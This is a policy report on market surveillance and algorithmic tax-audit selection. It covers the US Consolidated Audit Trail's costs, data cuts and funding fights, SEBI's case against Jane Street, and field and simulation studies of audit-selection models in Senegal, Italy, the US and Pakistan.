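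Fuller records came piecemeal. A legal settlement in 1996 required the predecessor of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build an audit trail for shares listed on Nasdaq, and another in 2000 required a group of options exchanges to build one for options. (An option is a contract giving its holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price.) The SEC describes combining these sources as cumbersome, slow and error-prone, partly because they often had no common fields to match on.

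In the "flash crash" of 2010, US share indices temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes. Afterwards, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*, the SEC ordered a market-wide record, which became the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to design the system together, and in 2016 it approved their plan. Brokers began reporting in phases from 2020, and on 15 July 2024 the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the CAT was fully in place.

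The CAT records every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and exchange-listed options. Each firm that handles an order attaches its own identifier, and the central system links these identifiers to trace the order from the customer's instruction to the final trade or cancellation. A separate code marks all of a customer's orders, whichever broker they went through. With the linked identifiers and the customer code, regulators can see the two-exchange version of the spoofing example.

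By the time the system was finished, fourteen years after the crash, the market was producing far more quotes. The feed that publishes US options quotes carried about 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017. By March 2025 it carried 243.8 billion, nearly 28 times as many, which means the volume doubled about every 20 months. An overseer that takes a decade to build such a system has to design it for a volume that nobody can forecast.

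The CAT is also slow compared with the trading it records. Firms must report each day's activity by 8 a.m. the next day. Regulators receive the raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day after the trade, firms have until the third day to correct errors, and the corrected and linked version is due on the sixth. Regulators are therefore likely to take some days to detect a scheme that runs across several markets, even if their software recognises it as soon as the data arrives. This is fast enough to build a case but too slow to stop a spoofer who finishes in a second. Exchanges have faster feeds of their own order books, but each feed covers only one market.

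### The cost of keeping up

The 2016 plan projected that the CAT would take in more than 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion over a year of 252 trading days. It took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total averages about 611 billion events per trading day, more than ten times the projected daily figure.

The SEC estimated in 2016 that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. The table divides these costs by the number of records, using the 2024 volume for both budgets because the release gives no volumes for 2025 or 2026.

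| | Records a year | Yearly cost | Cost per million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 plan | 14.6 trillion | $55.8 million | $3.82 |
| Original 2025 budget | 154 trillion (2024 volume) | $248 million | $1.61 |
| 2026 budget | 154 trillion (2024 volume) | $156 million | $1.01 |

On these figures, volume was 10.5 times the forecast, while cost before the cuts was 4.4 times the forecast. Cost per record was therefore 58% below the forecast, or 74% below it using the 2026 budget. If trading has grown since 2024, the cost per record is even lower. This is a rough comparison of a forecast with later budgets, and the plan's volume is in "records" while the later figures are in "events". But these differences would have to cause a very large error to reverse the result.

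So the mechanical part of surveillance scales well. Storing and sorting ten times as many records costs much less than ten times as much, whereas a team of people reading them would have had to grow about tenfold. This fits the bottleneck calculation earlier in the report, where work that software can do is rarely the limit.

The total bill still rises unless the cost per record falls as fast as the volume grows. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of events grew by about 19% a year. If that growth continued and the cost per record stayed at its 2026 level, the bill would double in about four years. To keep the bill flat, the cost per record would have to fall by about 16% every year. Exchanges also want to stay open longer, which could add more volume. The firms that pay for the CAT see and complain about the total bill, not the cost per record.

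### What the savings removed

The fall from $248 million to $156 million came partly from running the system more efficiently and partly from doing less. In December 2024 the SEC relaxed the requirements for processing, searching and storing options market makers' quotes, and let the operator move older raw data to cheaper storage. In September 2025 it loosened the deadlines for linking orders, the rules for handling late records and the requirements for an online search tool. The 2025 budget fell to $228 million in May and $188 million in November.

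Another order in March 2026 added a spending cap and shortened how long the system must keep its data. The exchanges and FINRA may now delete all data older than three years, and they may delete options market makers' quotes and the consolidated feed of options prices after six months.

These two kinds of data are the obvious place to save money because they are so large. One company's shares can have hundreds of options, each with its own price and expiry date, and a market maker may revise its quotes for all of them when the share price moves. Most of these revisions are routine, but an investigator would use them to show how the market reacted to a false order. If a complaint about spoofing in options arrives eight months after the event, the suspect's own orders should still be in the CAT, but the market makers' quotes that would show the effect may be gone. The investigator would then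 have to look for those quotes elsewhere, such as in the exchanges' own records.

Firms must still report their orders by the next morning, but the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) can now support only a less thorough check of older options trading. Cost per record doesn't reflect that loss of coverage.

The record also has other kinds of gaps. Spoken offers on exchange trading floors are exempt until July 2030. FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail* lists mistakes its examiners find at firms: missing orders, inaccurate fields, and errors that firms corrected late or not at all. The same guidance allows a broker's clock to be off by up to 50 milliseconds. Two brokers' clocks could therefore differ by a tenth of a second while both comply, and that is as long as the interval between the sale and the cancellation in the spoofing example.

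### Removing the names

The original plan would have stored customers' social security numbers, dates of birth, names and addresses alongside their trades. Critics saw this as a government database of every American investor and an obvious target for thieves. The SEC dropped social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers in 2020. In February 2025 it dropped names, addresses and years of birth for US individuals. The SEC's *Exemption From the Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) explains that a thief could use these details to impersonate a customer and get into an account. On 13 January 2026 the SEC made the exemptions permanent, extended them to companies and foreign customers, and allowed details already collected to be deleted.

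Regulators can use the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to follow one customer's orders across brokers. Each broker converts the customer's tax number into a coded value, and a separate part of the CAT converts that value into a customer code that is the same at every broker. To learn who the customer is, investigators must ask the broker, usually through the blue-sheet system from the 1980s.

This change may be sensible. A pattern detector doesn't need names, so removing them hardly affects detection, and it makes a breach of the database much less damaging. Mark Uyeda, then the SEC's acting chairman, said that names were not necessary for the CAT's purposes and that the agency had ample other tools. But some work that was automated now has to wait for people. If a suspicious pattern involves accounts at 20 brokers, the investigator sends 20 requests and may be unable to go on until the slowest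 broker has replied.

The code is also less reliable for foreign customers. A person who shows different brokers different identity documents may end up with several codes, and the SEC has acknowledged that this could hide the full extent of that person's trading. The exchanges raised the idea of abolishing the codes to save money, without formally proposing it. Industry groups objected that regulators would then send brokers many more requests, and the New York Stock Exchange said its exchanges need the codes to do their regulatory work.

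### Who pays for the record

Exchanges and FINRA jointly own the CAT and share its costs with brokers. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that let exchanges pass their share on to brokers. A federal appeals court struck down the formula in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges do this, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains. For a time after the ruling, the CAT ran on reserves collected under that formula.

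In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary replacement, under which the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the cost. Brokers therefore pay two-thirds but have no vote on the committee that runs the system. The plan bars the CAT from billing brokers after March 2028. Opponents challenged the plan in court within days of its approval. FINRA objects that four groups of affiliated exchanges hold 21 of the committee's 27 votes and can impose costs on the rest.

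In its April 2026 concept release, the SEC invited comment on the whole arrangement, including whether to abolish the CAT. Some conservatives had wanted it abolished, and Project 2025, a policy programme to which the SEC's current chairman Paul Atkins contributed, had called for this. The exchanges replied that there was "no realistic fallback" (Corso 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*). SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, had long complained of cost overruns and closed decision-making. It asked the SEC to pay for the system out of the agency's own budget, and repeats the request in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*.

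On 20 November 2026 the agency proposed to do roughly that. Under the proposal, exchanges and brokers would report largely the same information as they do now, but to the SEC or an operator it chooses, and Congress would fund the system. The SEC will take comments for 60 days after the proposal is officially published (SEC, 2026). National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* notes that the SEC has not settled who would operate the database or on what terms the exchanges would hand it over. In August, before the formal proposal, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

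Public funding of the CAT would end the argument between exchanges and brokers over who pays for it. Customers will probably bear much of the cost either way, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, which generally pass them on. The budget that Congress sets for the SEC pays for its investigators but doesn't currently cover the CAT. If it covered both, a year of heavy trading could force the agency to choose between storing the extra records and employing people to act on them, unless Congress provided more money.

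### What happens after an alert?

FINRA does much of the surveillance. It monitors trading across markets under contract for the organisations that run 35 US exchanges, and it oversees more than 3,200 brokerage firms. In *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI*, its chief executive, Robert Cook, writes that it runs many algorithms that use AI to review hundreds of billions of market events a day. FINRA adopted AI for this work years ago because spreadsheets and similar tools could no longer handle the volume. When an alert looks serious, staff investigate, or refer the matter to the SEC or another agency if it falls outside FINRA's jurisdiction.

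This is strong evidence of broad coverage, since software screens essentially the whole reported market every day, which no team of people could do. But Cook does not say how many alerts the algorithms produce, how many of those alerts staff investigate, or how many lead to a referral or a penalty. Without those figures, we cannot tell whether FINRA's capacity to investigate and act on alerts has grown with its coverage.

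Even a very selective system would produce a lot of work at this scale. If the software raised one alert for every billion events, it would have raised about 460 alerts a day in 2023 and 611 a day in 2024. If each alert took an hour to review, the increase would occupy about 19 more analysts working eight-hour days. The real increase may well have been smaller, because much of the growth in events consists of routine quotes that raise no suspicion. It could have been larger if faster trading creates new patterns that the software can't yet dismiss.

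FINRA has also begun using generative AI to help its staff. It gave all staff access to an internal chat tool in May 2025, and about 40% were using it each week when Cook wrote. They use it to summarise documents, compare versions and help review firms' risks. Another tool summarises investor complaints, of which FINRA receives more than 10,000 a year, so that investigators can respond sooner. Cook estimates that the tools in use and in development will save "many thousands of hours" a year.

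At 1,800 working hours a year, a saving of 20,000 hours would equal about 11 full-time employees. That is useful but modest beside the growth in trading, as the number of market events rose by a third in 2024 alone. The estimate is FINRA's own, includes tools that staff do not yet have, and covers all its regulatory work, not just surveillance.

The SEC takes over the cases that FINRA cannot pursue, and brings its own. It has used CAT data in court, for example in a case about an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (trading ahead of someone else's large order for profit). That case shows that the data can support a prosecution, but it is little evidence of capacity, which depends on how many cases the enforcement staff can carry at once and how long each takes. Having more records doesn't change the length of an interview or a court hearing.

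The share of credible alerts that nobody has time to investigate would be a better measure of whether surveillance has kept up than the number of SEC cases. The number of cases could fall because there is less misconduct, there are fewer investigators, policy has changed, or a few very large cases occupy most of the staff.

### Jane Street in India

In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) temporarily barred the US trading firm Jane Street from the country's markets and accused it of manipulating a share index. The firm denies the accusation. The case is useful because the press has reported many of its steps, including those between the first suspicion and the order.

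The index, Bank Nifty, tracks the shares of large Indian banks. Traders can buy and sell options on it, which pay out according to its level on the day they expire. According to Tiwari (2025), in *SAT admits Jane Street appeal against Sebi in Bank Nifty manipulation case*, SEBI alleges that Jane Street bought bank shares and futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date) to push the index up. While the index was high, the firm allegedly held options positions that would gain from a fall, and it then sold the shares and futures.

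A firm could lose money trading shares to move an index and still make a large overall profit from its options on that index. In a hypothetical example, buying and then selling the shares loses 60 million rupees but moves the index by 1%. If the firm's options gain 700 million rupees from that move, it makes 640 million rupees overall.

SEBI put Jane Street's gains on index options between January 2023 and March 2025 at 443.6 billion rupees. Its losses on shares and futures came to 76.9 billion, according to figures in The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026). The alleged scheme would be expected to produce this pattern, but lawful hedging can too, since a trader who takes opposite positions in two markets usually loses in one when the other gains. The net profit was 366.7 billion rupees, but SEBI alleges unlawful gains of only about 48.4 billion, or roughly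 $567 million. Its allegations concern 21 expiry days between January 2023 and May 2025.

| Date | Event | Months since January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Start of the period in SEBI's allegations | 0 |
| November 2024 | National Stock Exchange (NSE) reviews the firm's trading | 22 |
| December 2024 | SEBI's surveillance department completes its own review | 23 |
| February 2025 | NSE sends the firm a caution notice | 25 |
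| May 2025 | End of the period in SEBI's allegations | 28 |
| July 2025 | SEBI's interim order | 30 |
| October 2026 | Tribunal finishes hearing the dispute over documents | 45 |

SEBI's order against Jane Street came thirty months after the alleged conduct began. Overseers had been examining the firm for at least the last eight of those months. According to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*, reviews by NSE and SEBI's surveillance department found no proof that Jane Street had moved the index to profit from its options, and both recommended no further action. The firm says NSE's analysis covered about 16 of the 25 months then in question.

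Jane Street attributes the change to a complaint from a hedge fund manager in the United Arab Emirates, and says the case "flipped" within 20 days of the earlier reports. SEBI has not released the complaint, and the firm has an interest in making the change of mind look arbitrary. If its account is right, a person who knew the market recognised something that two surveillance teams had examined and dismissed.

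More data would probably not have helped those teams. The alleged manipulation in this case consists of executed trades, unlike the spoofing example, where the evidence is in cancelled orders that a trade record leaves out. Tiwari's *Jane Street to SAT* reports that SEBI told the tribunal it had not relied on order logs at all. The difficulty was deciding whether large purchases of bank shares and large positions in options were one scheme or two halves of an ordinary trade. The two SEBI departments disagreed about this, and Jane Street's lawyers say both used the same trading data.

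The firm says it was doing ordinary index arbitrage, buying something where it is cheap and selling the equivalent where it is expensive. According to Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, the firm's lawyers also argued that some of the bank shares moved in the opposite direction to its trades. If they did, that would weaken the allegation for those episodes, though perhaps not for all 21 days.

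Jane Street also says nobody told it what the limits were. NSE had cautioned it about "large" positions. The firm stopped trading for a few weeks, asked what "large" meant, and started again when, by its account, it received no answer. An internal SEBI report had mentioned a limit of around 5 billion rupees, measured by how much the options would gain or lose when the index moves. Jane Street also says SEBI developed one of its main concepts, "extended marking the close", only after its preliminary report. Marking the close means trading near the end of the day to influence the final price, and the extended version covers a longer period before the close.

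Surveillance software has the same weakness if the rule itself is unclear. A program can measure every position in the market to the rupee, but it can't raise an alert without a threshold, and more computing power would not have supplied one. Firms also need to know roughly where the threshold is before they can comply.

SEBI replies that the firm should explain its strategies instead of attacking the investigation, and that the order would "probably be vacated" if the explanation were satisfactory. This puts much of the burden on the firm, the only party that knows why its software traded as it did. The demand is reasonable when the firm's staff wrote the strategy, but it could be much harder to meet in a fully AI-run operation, where the people responsible for the trades might not know the reason for them.

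SEBI lifted its short ban on 18 July 2025 after Jane Street paid the disputed sum into an escrow account, but the firm had still not resumed trading in India by September, according to Republic Business' *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (2025). That month, the firm appealed for access to the earlier reviews, SEBI's correspondence with NSE and full trading records with the names of its counterparties. SEBI had handed over more than 10 gigabytes of data and refused the rest. It called the request a fishing expedition and said the appeal was delaying its investigation.

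Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, finished hearing the case on 21 October 2026 and said it would rule later. By then SEBI's order was more than fifteen months old, and SEBI still described the case as under investigation. The ruling will decide only which documents Jane Street may see. SEBI must still decide whether the trades were manipulative, and the firm could then appeal again.

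## Do algorithms choose better tax audits than inspectors?

Tax authorities can examine only a small share of returns in depth, so software that chose better ones could raise the yield of each audit without extra staff. In simulations on past data, trained models choose better than inspectors, sometimes by a wide margin. But when Senegal's tax administration let an algorithm choose half of a year's audits, the inspectors' choices uncovered more evasion.

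### How a risk model ranks returns

A tax authority can score returns using rules its staff write, for example by adding points when a firm reports less in sales than its customers report buying from it. Or it can train a model on past audits to estimate how much extra tax an audit of each return would find. Either way, it audits the highest-ranked returns first and works down the list until it has no auditors left to assign.

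The order in which a model ranks tax returns for audit depends on what it estimates. A return with a 30% chance of $20,000 in unpaid tax has an expected yield of $6,000, and one with an 80% chance of $5,000 in unpaid tax has an expected yield of $4,000. The first return ranks higher by expected yield, but the second ranks higher by the chance of finding something wrong.

A ranking of tax returns is hard to evaluate because the tax authority knows the true result only for the returns it audited. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the recorded result as *Y* = *ZY*\*, where *Y*\* is what an audit would find and *Z* is 1 if the audit took place and 0 if it didn't. Every unaudited return is therefore recorded as zero, whatever an audit would have found.

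A model trained on past audits can repeat the blind spots of the people who chose them. Suppose a town has 5,000 restaurants and 5,000 online sellers, and its tax office does 200 audits a year. The inspectors know restaurants well and audit only a few online sellers, all of which also run a shop. These sellers are the easiest to check and happen to be fairly honest.

| | Restaurants | Online sellers |
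|---|---|---|
| Past audits | 190 | 10 |
| Average tax found in those audits | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Average tax an audit of a typical firm would find | $4,000 | $6,000 |

A model trained on these audits estimates $4,000 for a restaurant and $1,000 for an online seller, so it assigns all 200 audits to restaurants and the office collects $800,000. Auditing 200 typical online sellers would have brought in $1.2 million. The 200 audits add only restaurants to the next year's training data, so nothing corrects the mistake. The usual test, which compares the model's predictions with past audits held back from training, would not reveal the mistake either, because 95% of those audits were of restaurants.

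Selective labels can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose suppliers tell inspectors that certain builders keep two sets of books, and the inspectors audit those builders and find $10,000 in unpaid tax each time. The tips are not in the data, so the model predicts $10,000 for every builder with a similar return, including honest ones that nobody reported.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* can establish only a range for an algorithm's performance, and only for certain ways of counting errors, if whoever chooses the cases has information that is missing from the data. A single figure requires assuming that audited and unaudited returns with the same recorded data do not differ systematically, and that every kind of return has some chance of an audit. The suppliers' tips violate the first assumption, and the inspectors' avoidance of purely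 online sellers violates the second.

### Senegal's field experiment

A field experiment avoids much of this difficulty because people carry out the audits the algorithm chose and record what they find. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports one in Senegal, where inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half.

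Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2018) described the trial's design in its registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*. The algorithm combined firms' tax declarations from 2012 to 2016 with customs records and public procurement contracts. It looked for discrepancies, such as declared sales below what third parties reported, and for anomalies, such as an unusually low profit rate for a firm's size and sector. Inspectors proposed their cases without knowing the algorithm's choices. The algorithm then selected the same number of firms, taking those with the highest scores.

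The trial covered full audits, which teams carry out, and short audits, which inspectors do alone. For full audits, inspectors received the three main reasons why the algorithm had picked a firm. For short audits, the researchers randomly gave some inspectors no extra information, some the three reasons, and some the three reasons plus a spreadsheet of four years of the firm's data. They also assigned the algorithm's cases to inspectors at random and randomised the order of each inspector's work, so that nobody could leave unwelcome cases until last.

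The registered plan had 317 full audits and 798 short ones, 202 of which the researchers picked at random. Inspectors and the algorithm chose only 16 of the same firms for full audits and 33 for short audits, or about a tenth of each side's choices.

Compared with audits that inspectors chose, those the algorithm chose were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. They also did not reduce corruption, which matters because one argument for taking the choice away from inspectors is that they may use it to spare friends or extract bribes.

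The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. In a 2024 abstract, Brockmeyer wrote that the two methods detected similar amounts of evasion, although inspectors' cases were more likely to uncover some. An earlier abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* put the shortfall at 89%, not 47%. According to *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), World Bank staff have since reproduced the later results from the data and code. This makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't show which measure of evasion is best.

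Unperformed audits explain some, but probably not all, of the shortfall. If they count as finding nothing, and completed audits found the same amount on average whether the algorithm or inspectors chose them, the shortfall depends only on completion rates. The 17-point gap in those rates would produce a 47% shortfall only if inspectors carried out 36% of their own choices. If they carried out 80%, the gap would explain a shortfall of about 21%, and the rest would have to come from the algorithm choosing less productive cases.

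According to Brockmeyer's abstract, the firms' observable characteristics don't explain why inspectors did fewer of the algorithm's audits. The inspectors may have resented cases they had not proposed, or known something the data didn't contain, such as that a firm had closed. An authority that wants to rely on a risk score has to find out which, because better management could fix resentment but not a list of closed firms.

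### Italy's simulated replacements

Italy had much more data to train a model on. *Refining public policies with machine learning*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, used about 19 million returns that sole traders filed for 2007 to 2012 and the results of 257,701 audits. The Italian Revenue Agency audited only about 2% of such returns.

The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits returns into groups by criteria such as whether revenue exceeds some amount, then predicts the average result in each group. The forest had 1,000 trees, and each split could use only a random 2.5% of the variables, which keeps the trees from all making the same errors. The variables included income, costs, assets, sales tax, location and line of business.

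Battaglini and colleagues trained one random forest to predict the evasion an audit would detect and another to predict the money the agency would recover. The two amounts differ a good deal because about 7% of audited taxpayers appealed and another 37% neither paid nor appealed in time. The researchers counted recovery as zero whenever a taxpayer appealed, didn't respond or paid only part. About half of all cases fell into this group, so their figures understate what the agency eventually collected.

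Dropping the tenth of actual audits with the lowest predicted yield would have lost the agency only 3.1% of detected evasion, so the model was good at predicting which audits would find little. This test has no selective-labels problem because the agency had audited every return involved.

It is harder to know which returns the agency should have audited instead. The agency has five years to audit a return, so it audited some returns that it had passed over in an earlier year. The researchers used these later audits to infer what an earlier audit would probably have found. They replaced the weakest tenth of audits with an equal number of these returns, choosing those with the highest predicted evasion. In a more cautious test, they used average returns as the replacements.

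| Change to the weakest tenth of audits | Detected evasion | Recovered evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | −3.1% | −2.8% |
| Replace them with average audits | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| Replace them with the best-ranked later audits | +39% | +29% |

To produce the 39% gain, the average replacement audit must have detected about 4.2 times as much evasion as the average audit overall. That is plausible for the top of a ranking, but the model ranked only returns that people had already chosen to audit. The simulation does not test whether it could find good cases among the great majority of returns, which the agency never audited.

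Battaglini and colleagues argue that the agency is unlikely to postpone promising cases on purpose, since the firm might go bankrupt in the meantime, and they find that later audits resemble the others. But the agency did eventually audit these returns. Auditing them earlier brings in the money sooner and perhaps more safely, but other returns would have to take their place in a later year's programme. The lasting gain is therefore probably below 39%, and the cautious estimate of 6.5% is a safer guide to what the agency could count on.

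Better selection also does not increase response capacity. The middle half of Italian audits took two to five months, and choosing them better would not shorten them. At the annual doubling used in the earlier bottleneck example, a 39% rise in yield would offset less than six months of growth.

### What should the model look for?

The American study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), is about what a model predicts. It examined about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014. Because the IRS does not record race, the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and calculated a range for the racial disparity in audits. They checked the method on returns from taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other records.

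The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which implies audit rates of roughly 1.2% to 1.7% for Black taxpayers and about 0.4% for everyone else. Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers that is larger for those with children. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to be audited.

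Selection for these audits is largely automated and does not use race. Differences in underreporting do not explain the disparity, which appeared at every level of underreporting. Elzayn and colleagues trace much of the disparity to what the audits target. The main programme for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed refundable credits (credits the government pays out even when they exceed the tax owed) and ignores other kinds of underreporting.

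Suppose one claimant wrongly lists a child and receives $3,000 too much in credits. Another hides business income and so owes $9,000 more, made up of $2,500 in overclaimed credits and $6,500 in unpaid tax. A model that predicts overclaimed credits ranks the first claimant higher, although auditing the second would find three times as much. Elzayn and colleagues found that the claimants with the most underreporting tended to have hidden business income and were disproportionately not Black. Returns from Black claimants seemed more likely to break the rules on claiming children.

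The researchers tested other prediction targets on nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, because random selection largely avoids the selective-labels problem. When a simulated model predicted overclaimed credits, it selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others. When it predicted all underreported tax, it selected them at a lower rate and detected more noncompliance from the same number of audits.

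The choice of target does not fully explain the actual disparity, which was larger than the difference in overclaimed credits would imply. Elzayn and colleagues suspect that some data, such as indicators of who has custody of a child, predict errors better for some groups than for others. They tested this on their own models because they could not publish the details of the IRS's model.

Changing the target would also make each audit more expensive, because hidden business income usually takes more effort to investigate. About 70% of US audits take place by mail, which is cheap and suits narrow questions such as whether a child lives with the taxpayer. The current target may therefore partly reflect what the IRS can afford to follow up. But the cheap cases are not necessarily the best value. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues,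 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners yields more than $12, compared with $5 for those earning below the median.

### Why do the results differ?

Senegal's result probably had more to do with its data than with its use of a simple score instead of a trained model like Italy's. Bachas and colleagues estimated that a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion there only moderately. The algorithm was a random forest, the same type of model as Italy's, according to their replication notes, *README* (2025). Italy's model was trained on a quarter of a million audits and had detailed accounts for every business, whereas Senegal had only recently digitised its records.

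An algorithm also has more to offer where the officials it replaces know less. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, a separate experiment on Senegal's property tax, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) found that an algorithm valued property better than officials did. They attribute the gap to officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with owners. An official valuing a building may not have seen inside it or know what its neighbours rent for, while a tax inspector may have dealt with the same firms for years.

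The comparison was also easier for Italy's model, which had to improve only on the worst tenth of inspectors' choices, while Senegal's score had to match inspectors' choices across half the programme. In the cautious Italian test, the entire gain came from dropping weak audits. This suggests that inspectors could propose cases and software could screen out the least promising, an arrangement the Senegalese trial did not test.

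Finally, the Italian and American simulations assume that every new audit would take place and that staff would carry it out as diligently as the old ones. Senegal shows that these assumptions can fail. If Italian inspectors had skipped 17% of the replacement audits at random, the 39% gain would have shrunk to about 32%. That is still large, so such failures alone could not reconcile the two results.

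None of these studies tested a language model, and the audits behind the recent Senegalese results began in 2018. A language model could read contracts, invoices and taxpayers' explanations, which might give it some of the information that inspectors have but a table of figures leaves out. It would still need audit results to learn which details matter, and it would face the same problem of having results only for taxpayers who were selected for audit.

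### Do the gains last?

A risk model is trained on returns that people filed without knowing its rules. Once they know the rules, they can file differently. Suppose restaurants report an average profit of 8% of sales, and the tax office audits any that report less than half of that, or 4%. A restaurant with sales of $1 million and a true profit of $100,000 reports $20,000, or 2%, and is audited. The next year it reports $41,000 on the same sales, or 4.1%, and is not audited.

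The tax office still gains, because the restaurant now declares $21,000 more. But if every restaurant learns the rule and reports 4.1%, the average falls to 4.1% and the threshold to about 2%. The owner can then go back to reporting $21,000. Comparing taxpayers with their peers works only while most peers report roughly the truth. A mismatch with a customer's or employer's report is harder to manipulate, because the taxpayer does not control the other record.

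Tax authorities therefore keep their rules secret. Elzayn and colleagues received information about how the IRS selects audits but could not publish anything that would help taxpayers manipulate their audit risk. Secrecy works well against individuals because they are rarely audited. At the overall US audit rate of 0.54%, a typical person would be audited about once in 185 years and would learn almost nothing about the rules from it.

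Secrecy protects the audit rule less well against tax preparers and software companies. Over 95% of US taxpayers use a professional preparer or guided software. If customers told the company about their audits, one with a million customers could compare about 5,400 audited returns a year with the rest, at the same audit rate. That could be enough to infer the main audit triggers, though Elzayn and colleagues do not report that any company has done so.

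Audits also change what people report afterwards, and a model that predicts only the money an audit finds leaves out this effect. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that face-to-face audits generally improve later compliance considerably, whereas audits by mail sometimes reduce it, possibly because a taxpayer who gets through a narrow mail audit learns how little the authority checked. If so, using software to send out many more cheap audits could raise an authority's audit yield this year but lower its revenue later.

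### What random audits add

Random audits reach returns that a model ranks low, so they show whether it still works. Suppose the office in the town with 5,000 online sellers picks 20 of its 200 audits at random. About ten will be of online sellers, which is enough to show the mistake if most of them owe around $6,000. But evasion is usually concentrated among fewer sellers. If one seller in ten hides $60,000 and the rest hide nothing, the average is still $6,000, yet there is a 35% chance that ten random audits will find no evasion. After five years and 50 such audits, the chance of finding none falls to 0.5%.

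Random audits take up staff time that could have gone to cases yielding more revenue. The Senegalese trial included random short audits but no random full ones, because the tax authority lacked the capacity. In the United States, the IRS's National Research Program audits a random sample of taxpayers, sampling some groups more heavily than others. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, so the programme accounted for only about 2% of audited returns for tax year 2014. Without it, Elzayn and colleagues could not have run their simulations in the same way.

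Pakistan went further and, in some years, assigned all its income tax audits at random. In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2025) used data from those years to train models that predict how much money an audit recovers, how it affects the taxpayer's later payments, and how much it costs. They then applied the models to years when the authority had targeted some or all of its audits. They estimate that the actual programme lost almost 173,000 rupees (about $1,700) per audit, while the models' selection would have gained 285,000 rupees (about $2,800). Choosing audits for their long-run effect also did better than choosing them for immediate recovery. These gains are simulated, and Pakistan's inspectors have not had to work from the models' list.

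Random audits can't correct for what examiners fail to find. If an online seller hides half its sales in an account that no examiner thinks to ask about, a random audit records the return as honest. A model trained on such results will give similar sellers a low risk score.

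## Why has AI not restored IRS audits of large partnerships?

The IRS has used AI to choose which of the largest US business partnerships to audit, after years of auditing very few of them. The software could process hundreds of thousands of returns, but the IRS selected only 82 for audit, and almost every case it had closed by the end of 2025 left the return unchanged. The fullest account is *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), from the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Its evidence points more clearly to a shortage of staff and time than to a bad model, though nobody has yet measured how good the model is.

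### Tiers and deadlines

A partnership is a business that two or more people or organisations own together. It files a tax return but pays no tax on its profit. It tells each partner its share of the profit, and the partners report those shares on their own returns. If a partner is itself a partnership, it passes its share on to its own partners. Some large partnerships have many tiers of partnerships and hundreds of thousands of partners.

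Suppose a partnership makes $10 million by selling a building. It has four partners, each a partnership with 50 partners. If ten of every 50 are also partnerships, with 100 taxpayers each as partners, and the rest are taxpayers, the profit ends up with 4,160 taxpayers. An auditor checking whether they paid the right tax has to follow the money through 45 partnerships. An error in one tier may look normal in the next, where the return just repeats the figure from the tier above.

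Auditing large partnerships used to be even harder because the law required the IRS to apply any correction to each partner's return. Since tax year 2018, the IRS has been able to apply corrections directly to most partnerships, although a partnership can still choose to pass them on to its partners.

The IRS generally has three years to assess more tax after a partnership files its return or after the return's due date, whichever is later. It usually won't open an audit with less than 12 months left, so it has about two years to decide which returns to audit. A partnership can agree to extend the deadline, but the IRS can't count on that when planning audits.

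TIGTA reports that between tax years 2011 and 2023, the number of returns from partnerships with at least $10 million in assets rose from 140,577 to 334,686, while the share the IRS audited fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%. That works out to about 3,800 audits for 2011 and fewer than 335 for 2023. Growth in filings explains only part of the fall, since 3,800 audits would still have covered 1.1% of the 2023 returns. The 2023 rate could rise a little as the IRS opens more audits, but the rate for 2019 was also about 0.1%, and the IRS has less time left to audit returns from that year.

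### From 282,884 returns to 82 audits

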